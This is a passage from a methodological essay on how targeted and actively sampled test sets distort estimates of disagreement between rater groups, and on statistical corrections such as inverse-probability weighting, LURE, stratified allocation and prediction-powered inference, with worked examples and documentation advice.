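The models also scored much lower on the selected texts. On the label "child", the four models had F1 scores of 38% to 44%, compared with over 70% on the larger set from which those texts came. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the larger set kept the old labels for texts that nobody had relabeled. Neither result describes performance on the company's texts in general.

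### Explanations that hold only for the selected items

Testers often want to know why groups disagree, and may compare the topics or wording of contested and uncontested items. In a targeted set, the differences they find can reflect how the items were selected rather than why the groups disagree.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) shows a clear example of this distortion in a popular dataset of about 16,000 tweets. The dataset's creators had searched for subjects likely to attract abuse, including women's suitability as football commentators. As a result, the words that best predicted abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a dataset closer to a random sample of tweets, the ten best predictors were all offensive words.

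Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the first dataset and applied it to 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were. The classifier had learned more than topic words, since removing 25 of them from the dataset only lowered its F1 score from 80.5% to 74.7%. Some of the other patterns it learned also came from how the tweets were collected, because one person had written 99% of the racist tweets and two people had written over 70% of the sexist ones.

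Testers can easily make the same mistake with gaps between groups. If a tester takes comments about religion from heated arguments and comments about food from recipe pages, religion will seem to cause disagreement, though part of the difference may come from the arguments.

Selection can even hide a cause of disagreement or make an unrelated feature look like one. Suppose 10% of the items in a pool of 10,000 are about religion, and 5% of items are contested whatever their topic. The tester includes all the religious items, because the subject seems promising, and adds every other item that a perfectly accurate pilot found to be contested. The set then has 1,000 religious items, of which 50 are contested, and 450 non-religious items, all of them contested. An analyst who didn't know how the items were chosen would conclude that religion prevents disagreement, although the two are unrelated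 in the pool.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a dataset that someone else built. The classifier trained on the football tweets scored between 53% and 62% on five other datasets, which exposed the problem. A tester studying group gaps could likewise check an explanation for a gap against someone else's dataset. Wiegand and colleagues also suggest adding randomly chosen texts that mention a topic when that topic looks suspicious. In the religious example, the tester would choose the non-religious items at random too, so that both topics are selected by the same rule.

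### The case for a targeted set

A developer who wants to know which group a system follows when groups disagree doesn't need an average over the pool, and can learn this far better from a targeted set than from a random one. Of 400 random items from the example pool, about 20 would be contested, so an estimate of how often the system follows the larger group would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. With 300 contested items, the margin would be up to 6 points.

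A result from targeted items is valid if the claim is limited to contested items. For example, it can show that the system follows the larger group on 90% of the contested items, but not that it does so on 90% of requests. Gao and colleagues limit their claim in this way, describing their dataset as a difficult benchmark focused on disagreement and not as an unbiased sample of the company's texts.

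Targeted items can also be good training material. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows that the bias from active sampling can help when developers train a neural network on little data, and provides corrective weights for cases where it doesn't.

But a claim about contested items depends on those in the set resembling those left out, so the bias formula also applies here. In the previous section's example, a language model screened a pool containing 300 contested items of an expected kind and 200 of an unexpected kind. It kept 240 of the expected kind and 20 of the unexpected kind. If a system follows the smaller group on 60% of the expected kind and 10% of the unexpected kind, it follows that group on 40% of all 500 items but on 56% of the 260 that passed the screen.

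### When targeting understates disagreement

Targeting can also make the average gap too small, if the rule favors items on which the groups agree. Of the opening section's three items, X divides each group in half, Y gets few flags from either group, and only Z has a group gap (55 points). Suppose a pool is 10% items like X, 85% like Y and 5% like Z, and the tester keeps the tenth of the pool with the most overall disagreement. The whole set then consists of items like X:

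| | Average overall disagreement | Average group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.146 | 2.75 points |
| Test set | 0.250 | 0 points |

The same set exaggerates how much people disagree and conceals that the groups disagree at all.

A search based on familiar conflicts can miss the conflicts people are actually having. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) makes this point about filters for hate speech.

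HateDay suggests that researchers have overlooked political hate, such as calling the members of a party vermin, which made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in the German sample. In two-thirds of the 12 samples, its share of hateful tweets was much larger than the share of academic datasets devoted to it. Classifiers also missed it disproportionately in ten of the 12. Classifiers did better where the targets researchers had studied matched the targets people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76), though 12 samples can't show that the mismatch caused the errors.

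These findings are about hate speech rather than gaps between groups of raters, but a tester who draws items from the academic datasets also adopts their choice of targets. If supporters of different parties disagree about which political insults are acceptable, a test set with few such insults will understate how much they disagree.

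## Recovering pool-wide estimates from a targeted test set

A targeted test set can still give a fair estimate of the average gap in the whole pool if the tester selects items at random and every item in the pool has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The tester then weights each rated item by 1 divided by that chance, so an item that had a 1-in-95 chance of selection counts as 95 items. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*.

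### The two formulas

The standard formula is named after Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. As before, g is the size of an item's gap and π is its inclusion probability. N is the number of items in the pool, and the sum runs over the rated items:

Horvitz–Thompson estimate = sum of (g ÷ π) ÷ N

An item enters the sum with probability π and, if selected, contributes g ÷ π. On average it contributes g, so the tester's preference for some items does not bias the sum.

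In the previous section's pool of 10,000 items, the tester rated 300 of the 500 contested items and 100 of the 9,500 ordinary ones. The weights are therefore 500 ÷ 300 = 1.67 for each contested item and 9,500 ÷ 100 = 95 for each ordinary one. With average gaps of 0.40 and 0.04 respectively, the weighted estimate is (300 × 1.67 × 0.40 + 100 × 95 × 0.04) ÷ 10,000 = 0.058. This equals the true pool average, whereas the unweighted average was 0.31.

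The normalized version, or Hájek estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of N:

Hájek estimate = sum of (g ÷ π) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ π)

Here the weights add up to 10,000, so the two formulas agree. They differ when the number of selected items is left to chance. Suppose the tester selects each item independently at random and gets only 90 ordinary items instead of the expected 100. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate drops to 0.054. The Hájek estimate divides by 9,050 instead of 10,000 and is 0.060, which is closer to the truth.

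*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives a toy example of how much the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates can differ. Ten units all have the value 1. Nine have a 50% chance of selection and one has a chance of 1 in 100,000. If that one is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is about 10,000, while the Hájek estimate is still 1.

The Hájek estimate is slightly biased in small samples. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that it usually, but not always, varies less. Khan and Ugander show that this advantage shrinks when items with high values also have high inclusion probabilities, which is what targeting aims for. With separate lotteries in the example pool, the Hájek estimate still has the smaller standard error (0.0060 versus 0.0069).

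Neither formula corrects for chance variation in the ratings, which makes small gaps look larger, as it does in a pilot round. If two groups flag an ordinary item at 8% and 12%, then with 25 raters per group the observed gap will average 7 or 8 points instead of the true 4. Weighting such items by 95 carries this exaggeration into the pool estimate.

One solution is to estimate the average *squared* gap, from which the tester can subtract the expected effect of chance. If rA and rB are the observed rates and nA and nB are the numbers of raters, the corrected value for an item is

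(rA − rB)² − rA(1 − rA) ÷ (nA − 1) − rB(1 − rB) ÷ (nB − 1)

With fresh raters, this equals the true squared gap on average, though it can be negative for a single item. Multiplying it by the group shares a and b gives an estimate of the between-group part of the variance from the opening section.

### What the weights cost

Weighting removes the bias, but a targeted set may give a less precise estimate of the pool average than a random set of the same size. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15 among contested items and 0.06 among ordinary ones. Ignoring rater error and the finite size of the pool, the standard error for the 300/100 design is

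√(0.05² × 0.15² ÷ 300 + 0.95² × 0.06² ÷ 100) = 0.0057

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Ordinary items make up 95% of the pool, but the tester rated only 100 of them.

For a given number of items, *Neyman allocation* gives the most precise pool-wide estimate. It gives each part of the pool, or *stratum*, a share of the sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation. That product is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 for contested items and 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.057 for ordinary ones, so only about 12% of the sample should be contested items.

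| Design (400 items) | Contested items | Ordinary items | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, contested items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 300 | 100 | 0.0057 | 0.009 |
| Compromise | 150 | 250 | 0.0037 | 0.012 |
| Neyman allocation | 47 | 353 | 0.0032 | 0.022 |
| Random | about 20 | about 380 | 0.0052 | 0.034 |

Studying contested items and measuring the pool average therefore require different allocations. A tester who wants to do both can compromise on 150 contested items. The pool estimate is then more precise than with random selection, and the estimate for contested items is almost as precise as with 300.

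Random selection does poorly partly because the number of contested items it draws varies by chance. Fixing the sample at 20 contested and 380 uncontested items would lower the standard error from 0.0052 to 0.0034, close to the best possible. But a tester can do this only if they know in advance which items are contested.

### Setting the probabilities with a cheap screen

In the first phase of *two-phase sampling*, the tester applies a cheap screen, such as a few pilot ratings or a language model's predictions, to every item to guess which ones groups will disagree about. In the second, the tester uses the results to set each item's probability of selection, then pays for full ratings of the selected items. A poor screen makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

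The language-model screen from the section on active sampling was mediocre, flagging 1,000 of 10,000 items but only 260 of the 500 contested ones. If the tester rates 100 of the flagged items and 300 of the others, with weights of 10 and 30, the set will still contain about 34 contested items, compared with 20 in a random set, and the standard error will fall from 0.0052 with random selection to 0.0048.

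About eight of the 34 contested items will come from the unflagged part. Each has a weight of 30, so together they represent the 240 contested items that the screen missed.

Leaving out the unflagged items also biases the estimate of the pool's average gap. The Hájek estimate would be 0.134, the average gap among the flagged items. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 0.013, because it treats the gaps of the 9,000 unflagged items as zero. The true average is 0.058, and no reweighting of the flagged items can recover it.

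In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on existing human judgments of AI answers, aiming to recover the average judgment rather than a group gap. Every answer had an automatic score, and they revealed human labels for a quarter of them. Their basic method sorted answers into ten strata by score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size and weighted the results. Without these strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on three datasets of human preferences.

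Unequal allocation was riskier. Liu, Zou and colleagues used the scores to predict where human judgments would vary most and collected more labels there. On a dataset of 19 question-answering systems, this reduced the squared error for 13 systems, by half in the best case, but raised it by 72% in the worst case. For that system, the automatic scores in the top stratum were nearly all close to 1, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five, although human raters had rejected 23% of the answers in it. A tester could likewise collect too few labels on a topic if a screen predicts with high confidence that it divides nobody.

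Learning the allocation from a first batch of human labels can introduce bias if those labels also count in the final average. If the first few labels in a stratum happen to agree, the rule collects few more there, so the misleading labels keep a large influence. In the experiments on the 19 systems, this bias reached 1.8 percentage points for one system, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of runs. A tester can avoid this problem by using pilot ratings to set the probabilities and fresh ratings for the estimate.

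### Corrections for active sampling

In an active loop, predictions change after each round, so the tester can't calculate an item's overall inclusion probability in advance. But if the loop draws items by lottery, the tester can record the probability of each draw when it happens. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that this is enough to remove the bias. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use their estimator to measure a model's average error from a small number of labels. The same estimator, known as LURE, works for gaps:

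LURE estimate = average of (v × g) over the M rated items

v = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here m is the position of the draw (first, second and so on) and q is the tester's probability of drawing that item from those still left. If all remaining items had the same chance, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. In a pool of 10,000 with 400 draws, an item drawn first with ten times the average chance gets a weight of 0.14, and one drawn first with a tenth of the average chance gets a weight of 9.6.

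LURE requires that the tester know every q and that every remaining item have some chance at every draw, but the predictions don't have to be good. Kossen and colleagues explain that the estimate is most precise when the tester draws items in proportion to their true values, which here means favoring items with large gaps. If the tester could predict the average gap for each kind of item in the example pool, this rule would select about 138 contested items and 262 ordinary ones, with a standard error of about 0.0036. Active testing can therefore serve both of a tester's purposes when the predictions are accurate.

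Such predictions can take little compute. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model guiding the selection can be smaller than the one being tested and doesn't need retraining during the loop. But poor predictions can make LURE less precise than random sampling. If an item with a tiny chance of selection is picked, it gets a very large weight, so a large gap on that item can dominate the estimate.

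In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, two versions of LURE failed to beat random sampling at estimating language models' accuracy on four benchmarks. The researchers then had a weaker model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions into strata by how much the answers differed in meaning. They labelled somewhat more questions in the strata where answers varied more, which reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. Their rule prevents extreme weights by never sampling one stratum at more than 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding.

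### Adding predictions to the estimate

Predictions can also enter the estimate itself. In *prediction-powered inference*, the tester averages the predicted gaps over the whole pool and uses a random sample of rated items to correct that average. If the predicted gaps average 0.100 and turn out to be 0.042 too high on the rated items, the estimate is 0.058. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend this to unequal probabilities. With f for an item's predicted gap, their estimate is

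active inference estimate = average of f over the pool + sum of ((g − f) ÷ π) over the rated items ÷ N

This is the Horvitz–Thompson formula applied to the prediction errors. The best π is proportional to the expected size of the error, so the tester should favor items that the model is likely to predict badly. If the model correctly predicts a large gap between groups on an item, rating that item adds little to the estimate, although the item may be well suited to a test of contested items.

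Zrnic and Candès assume that the pool is a random sample from the target population, so their confidence intervals apply to that population. Their method, active inference, also requires known selection probabilities and a prediction for each item that doesn't depend on the item's own label. In their experiments on opinion polls, census data and proteins, it needed up to about 80% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) mentions a later version that selects items using a language model's stated confidence.

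The savings depend on knowing where the predictions are wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rating from survey data, using a model trained on few examples. Active sampling did worse than uniform sampling because some inclusion probabilities were extreme. The paper combines the two methods by moving each probability towards the uniform one, by an amount chosen to minimize the expected error. In large samples, the result should be no worse than either method alone.

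In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine predictions with LURE by subtracting all or part of each item's predicted value before applying the weights. On two image datasets where random sampling beat plain LURE, their version was generally more accurate than both. They also provide confidence intervals, which require every item to have a minimum chance of being selected at every draw. They recommend subtracting the full prediction if it is highly informative and half of it otherwise. Since Gemma's simulated ratings of the DIVE images tracked human ratings only weakly, subtracting half seems safer for simulated gaps.

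Averaging a model's predictions without the correction leaves any bias the model has in the estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that this uncorrected average sometimes worked best when there were very few labels.

Simple strata may capture most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared active inference with their ten score strata on the 19 question-answering systems. Active inference had a lower squared error than the strata for only seven systems, and a version with robust sampling did so for only four. The robust version beat uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 systems, so it would have looked much better without the comparison to strata. Once the strata were in place, correcting the estimate with the same scores could reduce the squared error by at most about 5%.

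A more precise average doesn't guarantee a better ranking of systems. Unequal allocation improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often than proportional allocation did (97.2% of runs versus 99.1%). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance. It develops a ranking method for cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next.

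None of these experiments measured group gaps. A tester can use the methods by treating an item's measured gap as its label, but each label takes dozens of ratings and is still noisy. The sensible starting point for estimating the pool average is to divide the pool into a few strata and sample each in proportion to its size. A tester who also wants to study contested items can add extra items from the strata likely to contain them.

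### When there are no probabilities

Many of the test sets described earlier, including DICES and PRISM, have no usable inclusion probabilities, because there is no list of all the prompts people might have written. A tester can sample at random from the finished collection, but weighting the results then gives an average for that collection, not for everyday use.

Generated items raise the same problem. A random sample of the candidate prompts for PluriHarms would have represented only one model's rewrites of one benchmark. The genetic algorithm that chose the final 150 prompts also gave no candidate a known chance of being selected.

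Selecting the top scorers gives those items a selection probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. DIVE's rule did much the same wherever disputed pairs filled all the places. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make such a rule random. The tester can convert scores into selection probabilities, so that high scorers are more likely but not certain to be chosen, or add an exploration budget of random draws.

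If the tester has already rated the highest-scoring items, they can add a random sample of the rest. Suppose the tester took the 300 highest-scoring items, all of them contested, and now rates 100 of the remaining 9,700. Each of the 300 items has a weight of 1, and each of the 100 has a weight of 97. The estimate is again 0.058 on average, with a standard error of 0.0079. This works only if the tester still has the full list of items.

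### Three alternatives to weighting

The most reliable alternative is a *random reference set*, a random sample of items rated on the same questions as the targeted items and by a similar mix of raters. The tester should shuffle the two kinds of item together so that raters don't judge an ordinary item against a run of provocative ones. A reference set drawn from actual chatbot traffic can describe everyday use even when the targeted items were written by hand. The set can also supply the unselected items needed to measure how strict each rater is.

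A small reference set gives only a rough estimate. With 100 items from the example pool, the standard error is 0.010, so an estimate of 6 points has a margin of error of about 2 points. Even if none of the 100 items is contested, contested items could make up almost 3% of the pool.

Reweighting by content features requires no new ratings. If half of a test set is about religion but only 2% of traffic is, the tester can give religious items less weight until the shares match. This assumes that the selected items on each topic resemble the unselected ones, but targeting usually makes them differ. In the 300/100 design, suppose three-quarters of the selected items on every topic are contested. The average gap is then 0.31 for every topic, so reweighting the topics leaves the overall average at 0.31.

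Reweighting by the feature that determined selection works better but can still fail. DIVE includes 55 of the 2,308 pairs that had six "unsafe" labels, so each would get a weight of about 42. But DIVE included those 55 only where a combination of harm and topic had too few disputed pairs, so they may differ from the other 2,253.

Without a reference set or credible weights, the tester can limit the claim to the items in the set or, if the set is a random sample of a larger collection, to that collection. This requires no assumptions about unseen items, and it is the only honest option for many existing datasets. For a new dataset, even 100 random items from the pool are worth including, because nobody can add them once the pool is lost.

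### What to document

Other researchers can correct for targeting only if the dataset's documentation records how each item was selected. For the 300/100 design, the main entries might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the pool | 10,000 prompts, each with one reply, drawn at random from a week of chatbot traffic |
| Selection rule | Name and version of the screening model, its instructions, the cut-off score and any manual changes |
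| Inclusion probabilities | 0.60 for 500 items and 0.0105 for 9,500 |
| Pilot ratings | Separate file, with anonymous rater codes that show whether anyone took part in both rounds |
| Targeted result | Average gap of 40 points on the 300 contested items |
| Pool-wide result | Weighted average gap of 5.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.1 |

The documentation should also list the unselected items and their screening scores, or at least the number of items in each stratum. For DIVE, even approximate weights are uncertain because the figures for the size of its original collection conflict. If the tester used an active loop, the documentation should give the order and probability of each draw, because LURE's weights depend on both. It should mark items that a person added by hand as having no known selection probability, so that nobody includes them in a weighted average.
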